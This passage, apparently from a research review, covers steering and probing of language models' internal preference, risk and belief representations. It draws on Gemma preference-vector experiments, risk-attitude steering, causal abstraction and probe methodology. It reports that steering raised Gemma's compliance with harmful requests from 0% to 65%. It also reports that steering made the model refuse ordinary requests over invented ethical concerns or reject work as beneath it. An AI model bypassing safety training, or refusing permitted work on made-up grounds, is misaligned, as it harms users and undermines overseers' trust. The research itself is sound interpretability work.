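Gilg and colleagues tested whether the vector affects choices by adding it to the hidden states of one task's tokens and subtracting it from those of the other, at layer 23 of Gemma. They set the length of the added vector as a fraction, c, of the average length of a hidden state. Across 150 pairs of tasks, each shown in both orders, the probability of choosing a given task, excluding refusals, rose from about 0.01 at c = −0.06 to about 0.99 at c = +0.06. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

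The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other harmless, so steering can override a preference that safety training presumably made strong. Gilg and colleagues chose the range of c after looking at the results, but the effect is so large that this matters little.

Steering only one task had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, pushing one down reliably made the model avoid it, but pushing one up made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most harmless tasks highly.

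The vector may represent something broader than preference. It separates true statements from false ones, and steering along it while the model answered raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. In open conversation, strong downward steering made the model refuse ordinary requests over invented safety concerns, and strong upward steering made it reject work as beneath it. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every explanation based on how prominent a task is in the prompt.

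The vector seems to change how the model judges the particular content it is applied to, rather than merely marking a task as the one to pick. Using it to push down a routine detail in a long business request led the model, in 49% of cases, to raise ethical problems that weren't there. When a neutral passage elsewhere in the prompt was pushed down instead, the rate was 2%.

Random directions are a weak control here because they carry no meaning. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) steered models' trade-offs between pairs of values, and also tried steering each pair with directions fitted to other pairs. In 86% of 90 comparisons, a direction fitted to another pair shifted the judged balance between the two values by more than ten points. Much of the effect therefore came from something the pairs had in common. Berg and Kaiser compared a valence direction with directions for indoor or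 outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow. These other directions affected choice less than valence did in the five models where valence steering worked.

### What changes with the persona

The vector fitted without a persona also steered Gemma under all six personas that Gilg and colleagues tried, including a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and the evil persona. On average, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.05 to 0.95. The evil persona chose a harmless task over a harmful one when the vector favoured the harmless one, so the vector doesn't just strengthen obedience to the persona's description.

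In open conversation, the effect of the same steering depended on the character. It raised the evil persona's evilness rating from 3.14 to 4.9, while the default assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale. A fixed "evil" direction would have affected both ratings.

The personas share only part of their preference information. The evil persona's utilities correlate at −0.15 with the default assistant's, but the assistant's probe, applied to the evil persona's hidden states, predicts that persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.24. A probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have produced a negative correlation. The +0.24 is still far below the 0.87 that the probe achieves for the assistant itself.

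Probes did not always transfer to models trained to have a different character. A probe from the ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B predicted the preferences of eleven specially trained characters better than the ordinary model's own utilities did. In Qwen-3.5-122B, probes barely transferred between the default assistant and a version trained to be sadistic, whichever version they came from. A direction found in one version of a model may therefore not mean the same thing after further training.

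### Why steering peaks before reading does

Steering worked best in earlier layers than the probe did. An interchange intervention by Gilg and colleagues helps explain why. They showed Gemma the same two tasks in opposite orders and copied the hidden state at the end-of-turn token from one run into the other. If that state already encoded a choice such as "the first task", the model should switch to the other task.

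| Experiment in Gemma-3-27B | Where it acts or reads | Layers with the strongest results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | The tokens of the two tasks | 17–26, with a peak at 23 |
| Copying a state between runs | The end-of-turn token | 28–34 |
| Reading preference with a probe | The end-of-turn token | 26–35, with a peak at 32 |

The model probably evaluates each task at the task's own tokens first. Later tokens then draw on this information, and by about layer 28 the end-of-turn token holds the choice. Steering the task tokens after that is too late because their information has already been passed on. Copying the end-of-turn state had almost no effect up to layer 24, before the choice was present there, or from layer 35 on, after the model had used it. The probe can still decode preference well beyond layer 35, where the information no longer affects the choice.

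The copied state seems to record which task the model prefers as well as where that task stands in the prompt. In a smaller set of runs, copying it changed the choice about 84% of the time. Renaming the tasks from A and B to 1 and 2 lowered this only to 75%, but replacing both tasks with unrelated ones lowered it to 31%. Gilg and colleagues call this evidence tentative. If it holds up, a probe at the end-of-turn token in the later layers may be detecting a decision the model has already made, and researchers should look earlier for the values that went into it.

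### Good reading without control, and control without necessity

In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted preferences even better than in Gemma, but steering hardly worked. The difference in choice probability between steering up and steering down was at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, and much stronger steering didn't help. The test used only ten pairs of tasks and six layers. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and steering along a single direction tends to work less well in such models.

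*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder version of the same gap in games. The base version of Qwen2.5 strongly represented the incentive to choose one action over another, but this incentive was only weakly reflected in its behaviour. Steering along the incentive direction shifted the model's preferences slightly, while steering along random directions had almost no effect.

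Gemma's preference vector can steer the model toward almost any choice, but Gemma does not need it to choose. When Gilg and colleagues projected the vector out of every token's hidden state, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same, even at layer 23. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% the same. Their simplest explanation is that the model spreads the choice over many directions, and removing a random direction disturbs some of them.

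### Value with the probability left out

None of these experiments on value shows that a model weights value by probability. When Gemma chose a task, there was no uncertainty about which task it would do.

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) came closer to a gamble by making Gemma-2-9B trade points against pain or pleasure. The model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt attached either pain to choosing 3 or pleasure to choosing 2. Steering along the difference between the average hidden states for pleasure and pain changed how strongly the model favoured 2 over 3. This is hard to interpret as a change in value, because pain for 3 and pleasure for 2 both favour choosing 2. The pain and pleasure were also certain, so the model had no probability to take into account.

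Both designs could include chance. Suppose that a model chooses between doing task B for certain and a lottery that gives task A with probability p and task C otherwise. The lottery's expected utility is

$$U(\text{lottery})=p\,U(A)+(1-p)\,U(C)$$

If steering A's tokens adds 2 to U(A), the lottery's expected utility rises by 2p, which is 0.2 when p = 0.1 and 1.8 when p = 0.9. If steering merely made any offer that mentions A more attractive to the model, the shift would be the same at both probabilities. The steering would have to be weak, because at c = 0.06 Gemma already chooses the steered task 99% of the time, which leaves almost no room to detect a difference between the two shifts. A limited search found no study that steers value while varying probability, though one may exist.

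## Steering how much risk a model takes

People can judge skydiving to be dangerous and do it anyway. A model might likewise use separate representations for judging how risky something is and deciding whether to take the risk, or it might use one for both. Zou and colleagues extracted their risk reading vector from texts about more and less risky actions, so it concerns judgement. Other researchers have since steered how much risk models take in gambles and games. In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the evidence so far suggests that what changes a model's gambling is mostly separate from what changes its description of itself as a risk-taker.

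### A preference map from 3,000 choices

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, who recovered the dice probabilities, also used Gemma-2-9B's own choices to look for a risk direction. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, they offered the model two gambles at a time. Every gamble paid $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities differed. The chosen gamble stayed for the next round, and a new one with random probabilities replaced the other. The prompt showed only the current pair, in random order.

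This is a version of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores an unknown distribution by taking a random walk through it. Here the distribution π describes how strongly the model prefers each possible gamble. Zhu and colleagues assume that the model chooses a new gamble z′ over the current gamble z with probability

$$A(z',z)=\frac{\pi(z')}{\pi(z)+\pi(z')}$$

Suppose the current gamble, z, offers a 20% chance of $100, a 30% chance of $50 and a 50% chance of nothing, and the new one, z′, offers 40%, 20% and 40% chances of the same outcomes. If the model would choose z′ 75% of the time, π(z′) must be three times π(z) for moves between the two gambles to balance (1 × 0.75 = 3 × 0.25). Over a long walk, gambles close to z′ therefore turn up three times as often as gambles close to z. After 3,000 choices, Zhu and colleagues smoothed the results into a map of the model's preferences over all gambles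 of this kind.

The method works only if the model is somewhat inconsistent in its choices. A model that always took the better gamble would move towards a guaranteed $100 and stay there, so the map would show little about other gambles. The map also tests expected utility theory, which predicts straight, parallel lines of equal preference because expected utility is a weighted sum of the probabilities. Gemma's map didn't have this shape, and it didn't fit prospect theory either.

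To find a matching direction, Zhu and colleagues described each gamble to the model, asked for one word on how appealing the gamble was, and recorded the hidden states. They then predicted each gamble's value on the map from those hidden states using Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. They rescaled each layer's weights to length 1 and used them as that layer's steering vector.

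A vector fitted this way may not represent risk attitude. Even a cautious person prefers a better chance of winning $100, so the map mixes the general appeal of a gamble with the model's willingness to take risks. Comparing only gambles with the same expected value, such as a guaranteed $50 and a 50% chance of $100, would have isolated risk attitude much better.

### From gambles to everyday risks

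Zhu and colleagues tested the vectors on four choices that are well known from research on human decisions:

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Expected value of the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | Win $3,000 | $3,200 |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | $5 |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 | −$3,200 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | −$5 |

Adding the vector at every token made Gemma more likely to gamble, and subtracting it made Gemma more cautious. A vector fitted to the model's stated maximum price for each gamble also steered its choices. But a vector built from contrasting word lists, with words such as "danger" and "hazard" in one and "safety" and "protection" in the other, had little effect.

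*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) reports a similar effect in a lottery game. Without steering, the models switched to the risky option when its reward reached about 125 tokens (the game's currency), and stronger steering towards risk lowered that threshold. Steering shifted the models' choices more smoothly than prompting, where slight changes of wording could have large and unpredictable effects.

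Zhu and colleagues also had Gemma rate 150 real-world risks, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses, from 1 to 7. Their vectors shifted these ratings and changed how the model completed sentences about the same activities. With positive steering at the last layer, the model more often used phrases such as "slightly risky", and with negative steering it used words such as "wrong".

The vector fitted to the preference map affected choices most at layer 39 of 42, but affected ratings most at layer 8. Zhu and colleagues compare this to human psychology, in which perception comes before decision. However, each layer has its own vector, so these results don't show that one direction controls both outputs. The vector fitted to the prices affected ratings most at layer 28, so the early peak also depends on how the experimenters measured preference. The two vectors are supposed to represent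 the same preference, and their weights had a correlation of 0.64 at layer 41, but only 0.04 at layer 10, near the layer 8 peak for ratings.

The choice results also have weaknesses. The paper reports no comparison with random directions. The gamble is option A in the sample prompt, and the paper doesn't mention swapping the options in this test. If the gamble always came first, a vector that made the model choose the letter A more often would look like one that made it take more risks. The results also can't distinguish risk attitude from optimism. A more optimistic model would assign a higher probability to winning and a lower one to losing, which would make the gamble more attractive in all four choices. Tests on a smaller Gemma model with 2 billion parameters couldn't settle these questions, because that model always chose the gamble even without steering.

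### Fitting a risk attitude and training a new one

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) measured risk attitude by fitting utility functions to models' choices between pairs of lotteries. They tried about ten types of function on six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best function predicted 93.9% of new choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 82.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 60.1% for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They rightly warn that a function that predicts a model's choices badly is a poor guide to the model's risk attitude.

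A good fit can mislead too. The best function for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, named after the economists Epstein and Zin, far outperformed CRRA (constant relative risk aversion), a standard function that predicted only 55.8% of the choices. But for a single lottery with prizes rᵢ and probabilities pᵢ, and apart from small constants added for numerical stability, the Epstein–Zin function ranks options by

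$$\left(\sum_i p_i\,r_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

CRRA ranks them in the same order if its risk aversion is also α. The fitted α was 3.53, which makes an even chance of $200 or $500 worth about $253, well below its expected value of $350. CRRA could have described this caution just as well. The fitting procedure probably missed this because, at that α, the CRRA utilities of $200 and $500 differ by less than a millionth, so the chooser looks almost indifferent. The gap between 93.9% and 55.8% therefore probably reflects the fitting procedure more than Llama's attitude to risk.

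Wang and colleagues then tried to change the models' attitudes to risk. On a 13-question risk tolerance test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 15.9 when told to play a cautious investor and 44.6 when told to play an aggressive one. These instructions gave only rough control. To aim for a specific attitude, Wang and colleagues put up to 40 sample choices from a target utility function into the prompt, but the models' choices didn't match the target any better.

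The most successful method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one in each pair. After this training, the models matched 85% to 98% of the choices made with the target function. A perfect score was impossible because those choices were partly random.

This training also affected how risky the models judged activities to be. DOSPERT is a questionnaire about 30 activities, such as betting a day's income at the races or riding a motorcycle without a helmet. It asks how likely someone is to do each one and how risky it seems. Wang and colleagues gave it to Qwen2.5-7B and to three versions trained on lottery choices. The version trained to seek risk was the most willing to take financial risks, and it consistently rated the activities as the least risky. The models differed much less in their willingness to take risks outside finance.

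Training a model on gambles can change both what it reports and how it judges risk. But training adjusts many weights at once, so it could change several separate representations. To test whether the model uses one representation for both, researchers need to make the same internal change while the model acts and while it reports.

### The same vector in games and questionnaires

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters while each model either made a decision in a game or answered a questionnaire. For each model, they used the same vector and layers, and a matched strength, in both tasks.

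One game, the Columbia Card Task, has 32 face-down cards, including a known number of losing cards. Each winning card adds points, and a losing card ends the round with a large penalty. The model states in advance how many cards it will turn over. In the other game, it states how many times it will pump up a balloon. Each pump earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point, and the model then loses the money. Kocielnik and colleagues measured how strongly each model favoured answers above half the maximum.

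The questionnaires were the part of DOSPERT that measures willingness to take risks and a 44-item personality test that doesn't mention risk. The researchers scored the personality test using a profile of human risk-takers, who tend to be more outgoing and open to experience, and less anxious, agreeable and conscientious.

They built vectors in nine ways, which fall into the four groups in the table. For the group based on the model's own choices, they used card boards with different numbers of losing cards and different gains and penalties. One method took the average hidden state for boards where the model would turn many cards and subtracted the average for boards where it would turn few. The other used a probe to separate the same two kinds of board. They also applied both methods to the balloon task.

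For every vector, Kocielnik and colleagues compared the output when they added it with the output when they subtracted it. They expressed this difference in standard deviations of the differences that random directions produced, and counted an effect only if it exceeded 3.5. The scaling matters because steering in general moved the card choices of some models about ten times as far as those of others. These are the median effects:

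| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions for the game, such as "Take maximum risks" | 6.2 | 6.9 on personality, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles that don't mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and personality profiles changed self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. They didn't change behaviour in any of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. Vectors from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations but hardly affected self-report.

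Kocielnik and colleagues increased the steering strength up to eightfold, but vectors made from descriptions and profiles still had an average effect on behaviour within the range of random directions. Weak steering therefore doesn't explain the difference. A few of these vectors increased risk-taking at high strengths, mostly in the balloon game, while others made Qwen more cautious in the card game. When the researchers put the same texts in the prompt instead, the effects were typically about 11 times as large, but descriptions of risk-takers still mainly changed what the models reported.

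The vectors built from the model's own choices affected behaviour most, but they probably don't represent a general willingness to take risks. Such a willingness should have carried over from the card game to the balloon game, where the vectors kept only 7% of their effect. Any sensible player turns more cards when there are fewer losing ones, so a vector built from the card boards may represent how favourable a board looks. It may also represent the answer itself, since Kocielnik and colleagues read the hidden state when the model was about to name a number. Adding the vector could then make the model treat a loss as less likely, or push it towards a different answer, without changing its willingness to gamble.

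### Removing the other explanations

Vectors from instructions seemed to be an exception because they changed both behaviour and self-report, but the instruction "Flip as many cards as possible" concerns quantity as well as risk. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore built 12 further directions for features such as large quantities, numerals and questionnaire format. One came from the difference between always turning over many cards and always turning over few, with no mention of risk. On its own, this direction changed card choices more than the vector from the risk instruction did.

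They then removed the component along these 12 directions from each steering vector and steered with the rest. The instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, and the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%. Weighted by the size of each vector's original effect, the figure for the instruction vectors was only 14%. Their remaining average effect did not exceed the random range at any steering strength. Most of the instruction vectors' apparent influence on risk-taking therefore came from cues about quantity.

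Kocielnik and colleagues used the same subtraction to test whether behaviour and self-report depend on a shared direction. They removed the component of the behaviour vectors that lay along the self-report vectors, and vice versa. The vectors kept 92% to 102% of their effects, so the vectors that change what a model does are nearly at right angles to those that change what it reports.

Directions that are separate where experimenters add them can still affect the same processing later. To look for this, Kocielnik and colleagues also removed directions from the model's hidden states at every layer and token, so that the model couldn't recreate them after the steering. Steering then lost much more of its effect. For example, removing the directions based on the model's own choices left the instruction vectors with only 29% of their effect on self-report. Kocielnik and colleagues don't interpret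 this figure, but it may mean that acting and reporting share some later stage, which could be as general as producing a numerical answer.

### Reporting caution while taking more risk

If behaviour and self-report respond to different directions, it should be possible to push them in opposite ways. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a behaviour vector B with a self-report vector S:

$$v=\operatorname{normalise}\left[(1-w)B+s\,w\,S\right]$$

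The weight w ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. When s = +1, both parts pushed in the same direction, either towards risk or towards caution, and when s = −1 they pushed against each other. Behaviour and self-report moved in the same direction in 91% of cases with s = +1, and in opposite directions in 77% of cases with s = −1 (69% to 89% for individual models). The models could therefore be steered to describe themselves as more cautious while taking more risk, or the reverse.

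This result is partly expected from the setup. If B moves only behaviour and S moves only self-report, adding them should move both, and flipping the sign of S should reverse only the self-report. The test also counts only the direction of each change, so a very small change qualifies. The result is interesting because the models showed little tendency to keep the two outputs consistent. There was some, especially in Ministral-3-8B, where opposing combinations reached their target 29 percentage points less often than matching ones. This tendency was stronger when the behaviour vector also had some effect on self-report.

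### Why the two steering studies seem to disagree

A vector fitted to Gemma's preferences between gambles also changed its ratings of everyday risks. Vectors fitted to the other four models' choices in games barely changed their answers to questionnaires. The designs differ in ways that could account for this:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Kocielnik and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the choice-based vector | How strongly the model prefers each gamble | Boards or balloons where the model would take more or less risk |
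| Layers steered | The best layer for each test | The same layers for games and questionnaires |
| Question outside the game | How risky is this activity? | How likely are you to do it? What are you like? |
| Random directions as a control | None reported | Eight per model |

The most important difference between the studies is probably the questions they asked outside the games. Zhu and colleagues measured the model's judgement of an activity, while Kocielnik and colleagues measured its description of itself. Both results could be right, since someone can rate bungee jumping as very risky and still be eager to do it. The choice of layers matters too. Picking the best layer for each test shows that steering can change choices at one layer and ratings at another, but showing that they share a representation requires a single direction that changes both.

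The vectors may also represent different things. Zhu and colleagues recorded hidden states while asking how appealing a gamble was, so their vector could include a general sense that something is good or bad. Adding it to a sentence about stealing cable TV made the theft sound less serious, which fits a shift in approval at least as well as a shift in perceived risk. The vectors based on card boards came from a narrower question about a number of cards, which has little to do with whether theft is wrong. Gilg and colleagues, whose preference vector controlled Gemma's choices between tasks, likewise found effects well beyond those choices.

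The studies agree that language about risk had little or no reliable effect on the models' choices. Lists of words about danger had little effect on Gemma's gambles, and descriptions of risk-takers had no reliable effect on how the other models played their games. Language and behaviour may not be separate in this way for every trait. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering towards altruism made models both sound more generous and give more to another player. However, strong steering away from altruism also increased the amounts they offered in two games, without a similarly clear reversal in ratings of their language.

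### A readable direction that doesn't move the wager

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied how human risk-taking depends on whether a past gain or loss is final. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, than after selling the shares at a loss. Walsh and Barkett found a direction in Gemma 3 4B by taking the average difference between its hidden states for final and paper outcomes. This direction separated the two kinds of outcome on new prompts, including some written by another model.

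At first, this direction also seemed to predict how much the model would bet. When the score along it was one standard deviation higher, the wager was 84 Swiss francs larger, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. When Walsh and Barkett controlled for features of the prompts, such as the topic and the size of the past gain or loss, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. The score and the wager had both varied with the type of prompt.

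Steering confirmed that the direction gave little control. Pushing towards final outcomes raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the steering strength, and pushing towards paper outcomes also raised it, by 12 francs. The median change was zero in every case. Gemma may still use the distinction between final and paper outcomes, because Walsh and Barkett steered at only one layer and only at the last token. The same kind of steering also barely changed Gemma's answer when they asked it directly whether an outcome was final.

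Given these results, the risk reading vector from 2023 might have no effect on whether the model accepts a gamble, even though it ranks descriptions of actions by how risky they sound. A direct test would steer the model along this vector during the card game and compare the effect with that of random directions. Varying the number of losing cards and the size of the penalty would help show whether any effect came from the perceived chance of a loss, from how bad the loss seemed, or from a greater willingness to gamble.

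## Testing whether the model itself does the combining

Steering a direction can show that it affects the output, but not what calculation the model does. To study the calculation, researchers write down the steps they suspect, change one of them inside the model, and check whether the output changes as it would if the model followed those steps. They have tried this on beliefs in small transformers, and on comparisons of prices, numbers and lengths in language models. Testing gambles takes a more careful version, because the simplest one can't distinguish multiplying from adding.

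### Swapping one step of an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a complicated system, such as a neural network, carries out a simpler algorithm. Suppose the algorithm is to multiply the chance of winning by the prize, then take the gamble if the result exceeds a sure amount. (The examples here treat utility as proportional to money.) A model reads two offers:

| | Chance | Prize | Product | Sure amount | Choice |
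| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First offer | 0.2 | €100 | €20 | €30 | Sure amount |
| Second offer | 0.6 | €10 | €6 | €5 | Gamble |

An interchange intervention copies part of the hidden state from the run on the second offer into the run on the first. If that part holds the chance of winning, the model should now act as if it had a 0.6 chance of €100, worth €60, and switch to the gamble. If it holds the prize, the model should act as if it had a 0.2 chance of €10, worth €2. If it holds the product, the model should value the gamble at €6. In both of these cases it should keep the sure €30, so other pairs of offers are used to distinguish the prize from the product. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

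The experimenter first has to find the right part of the hidden state, which may not be a set of individual coordinates. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden coordinates:

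$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2$$

The network answers "true" if h₁ and h₂ add up to more than 1.8. For the inputs (1, 1), h₁ + h₂ = 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the answer is "true". For (0, 1), h₁ + h₂ = −0.34 + 0.94 = 0.60, so the answer is "false". If h₁ held the first input, copying it from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run should change the answer to "true". But the sum after copying is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false".

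Each coordinate of the hidden state mixes both inputs, because the network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the hidden state back separates the inputs, and swapping the first rotated coordinate then gives 1.88 and the answer "true". Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. It leaves the network unchanged and gradually adjusts the rotation until swaps in the rotated coordinates produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

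Geiger and colleagues used this search on a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. It found subspaces for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" with 100% accuracy, whereas testing groups of individual coordinates reached only 60%. They then studied BERT, an early language model, on sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They again found a subspace with 100% accuracy, apparently for whether one word implies the other. However, a second rotation split it almost perfectly into one part for each word, so BERT still represented the two words separately at that point and had not yet computed the relation between them. In the equality network, the same attempt to split the subspace failed.

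This matters for expected utility because a subspace that holds a probability and a prize as separate values would pass every swap test meant for their product, since copying both values also determines their product. A researcher who finds a subspace that appears to hold the product has to try to split it into those two values before claiming that the model has multiplied them.

### A process with known beliefs

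A represented probability is easier to test if the experimenter knows what it should be. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on letters from hidden Markov processes, which move between hidden states and emit a letter at each step. One of these processes, called Mess3, has three states. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. State 1 then emits A with probability 0.85 and B and C with probability 0.075 each. State 2 favours B in the same way, and state 3 favours C.

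The best possible predictor, which sees only the letters, keeps a probability for each hidden state. Together, these three probabilities are its belief state. If η is the belief before a letter x, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x, the new belief is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The denominator makes the three probabilities add up to one. Before any letters, each state has a probability of 1/3, and after an A the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next letter is B, the update goes like this:

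| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Allow for a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Chance of emitting B in this state | 0.075 | 0.850 | 0.075 |
| Multiply the last two rows | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Divide by their sum, 0.163 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Without the earlier A, the B would have given state 1 a probability of only 0.075, so the belief retains information from earlier letters.

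Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 64-dimensional activations to predict the next letter, without showing it the hidden states of the process. They then fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the correct beliefs about those states. The correct beliefs form an intricate fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the map reproduced it closely. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

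In Mess3, a belief and the next-letter probabilities determine each other, so the map could have recovered only the network's next-letter prediction. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, in which different beliefs can imply the same prediction. The distances between the recovered beliefs matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-letter predictions (R² = 0.31). They got this result only when they combined the hidden states from all layers. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to perform Bayesian updates.

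### The most accurate probe changed nothing

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested whether directions like these affect the output, using the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They ran it on every sequence of one to eight letters and fitted two kinds of probe to the beliefs. Ordinary least squares minimises the squared error and nothing else. Ridge regression also penalises large weights, by an amount that depends on a number λ. To move the network to a target belief, they changed its hidden state just enough for the probe to read that belief. They then compared the network's next-letter probabilities with the correct ones for the target. Alignment search, which learns directions from the effects of swaps, served as a reference:

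| Method | Error when reading beliefs | Error after intervention | Variance along its directions | Angle to alignment search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 | 89.8° |
| Ridge regression, λ = 0.1 | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Alignment search | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |

The least-squares probe read the beliefs with about 40 times less error than the ridge probe. But intervening with it barely changed the output, and the resulting error was about 110 times that from intervening with the ridge probe.

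The reason lies in how each method sets its weights. Emneby and colleagues describe the hidden states by their principal components, which are uncorrelated with one another, so the weight on each component can be worked out separately. Let z_j be the position of example j along one component and f_j the quantity to predict, both measured from their averages. Ridge regression chooses the weight w that minimises

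$$\sum_j (w z_j-f_j)^2+\lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σz_j² + λ) = Σz_j f_j. Dividing both sides by the number of examples, n, turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

$$w=\frac{\text{cov}(z,f)}{\text{var}(z)+\lambda/n}$$

Ordinary least squares is the case where λ = 0. Dividing by the variance makes sense for prediction, because a component that hardly varies needs a large weight to contribute anything. But it also means that a nearly constant component can get an enormous weight for a faint correlation. Here is an invented example with two components, where the model uses only the first:

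| | Component the model uses | Component it ignores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with the belief | 1 | 0.001 |
| Weight with λ/n = 0 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Weight with λ/n = 0.1 | 0.244 | 0.010 |
| Smallest change that raises the least-squares reading by 1 | 0.0025 | 0.10 |
| Smallest change that raises the ridge reading by 1 | 4.1 | 0.17 |

An experimenter can raise the least-squares reading with a tiny change that falls almost entirely on the component the model ignores, so the model's behavior doesn't change. Raising the ridge reading requires changing the component the model uses.

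In a sample, chance can produce a small covariance between a component and the target even when the two are unrelated. This covariance is typically about σ_zσ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target, and n is the sample size. The least-squares weight is then about σ_f/(σ_z√n), which grows without limit as σ_z approaches zero. The Mess3 data contained every possible sequence of the chosen lengths, so sampling can't explain the covariance there, and Emneby and colleagues do not identify its source. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weights.

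Testing on new sequences didn't reveal the problem. With part of the data held back, the least-squares probe still had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error, but it still had no effect on the output. A control task with random labels would probably not have revealed the problem either, since 64 coordinates are too few to memorise labels for thousands of sequences.

The pattern was similar, though less extreme, in Llama-2-7B. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to the birth years of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999, using the hidden state at the end of each name. They then copied the hidden state's component along the probe's direction from one person to another and checked whether the model's expected decade of birth moved to that of the second person. Without a swap, the mean squared error was 13.7, a typical error of about 3.7 decades. Swapping along the least-squares direction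 left it at 13.7. The ridge direction reduced it to 7.1 and alignment search to 6.4, still a typical error of about 2.5 decades. In this case, testing the probes on new people would have given a warning, because the least-squares probe's reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the ridge probe's barely changed.

Ridge regression needs the right penalty, λ. As λ increased, interventions became more accurate and then less accurate, while the reading error only rose. Emneby and colleagues therefore chose λ by how well the interventions worked, so part of the ridge probe's success comes from causal data. Their derivation may help explain why the most accurate of the five utility directions from 2023 barely steered the model, though it doesn't cover logistic regression, which produced that direction. Using a ridge penalty also doesn't guarantee good steering. Gilg and colleagues used ridge regression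 for both of their preference vectors, but only the one for Gemma steered well.

### Beliefs and quantities in larger models

Language models also track beliefs about processes they encounter only in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, most of them designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Patching or steering the subspace the probes found left the models' predictions about as good as without intervention, but putting an unrelated belief there made them substantially worse. The researchers fitted the probes by ordinary least squares, so this result shows that such probes can find directions a model uses.

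*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) comes closer to testing combination. It studies a transformer that had learned to use a separate subspace for its beliefs about each of several interacting agents. When the experimenters replaced the belief about one agent, the network's predictions were almost as close to the correct Bayesian ones as they were without the change. The experimenters also blended the old and new beliefs in different proportions, and concluded that the network had learned how predictions depend on beliefs instead of memorising cases. So a transformer can use separately stored beliefs to make a joint prediction. However, this one was trained on data that rewarded doing so, and its task involved no payoffs.

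**Prices.** Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied a faster version of alignment search to Alpaca, a version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters that follows instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, and it was right 85% of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms:

| What the algorithm represents | Best interchange accuracy |
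| --- | --- |
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.85 or more |
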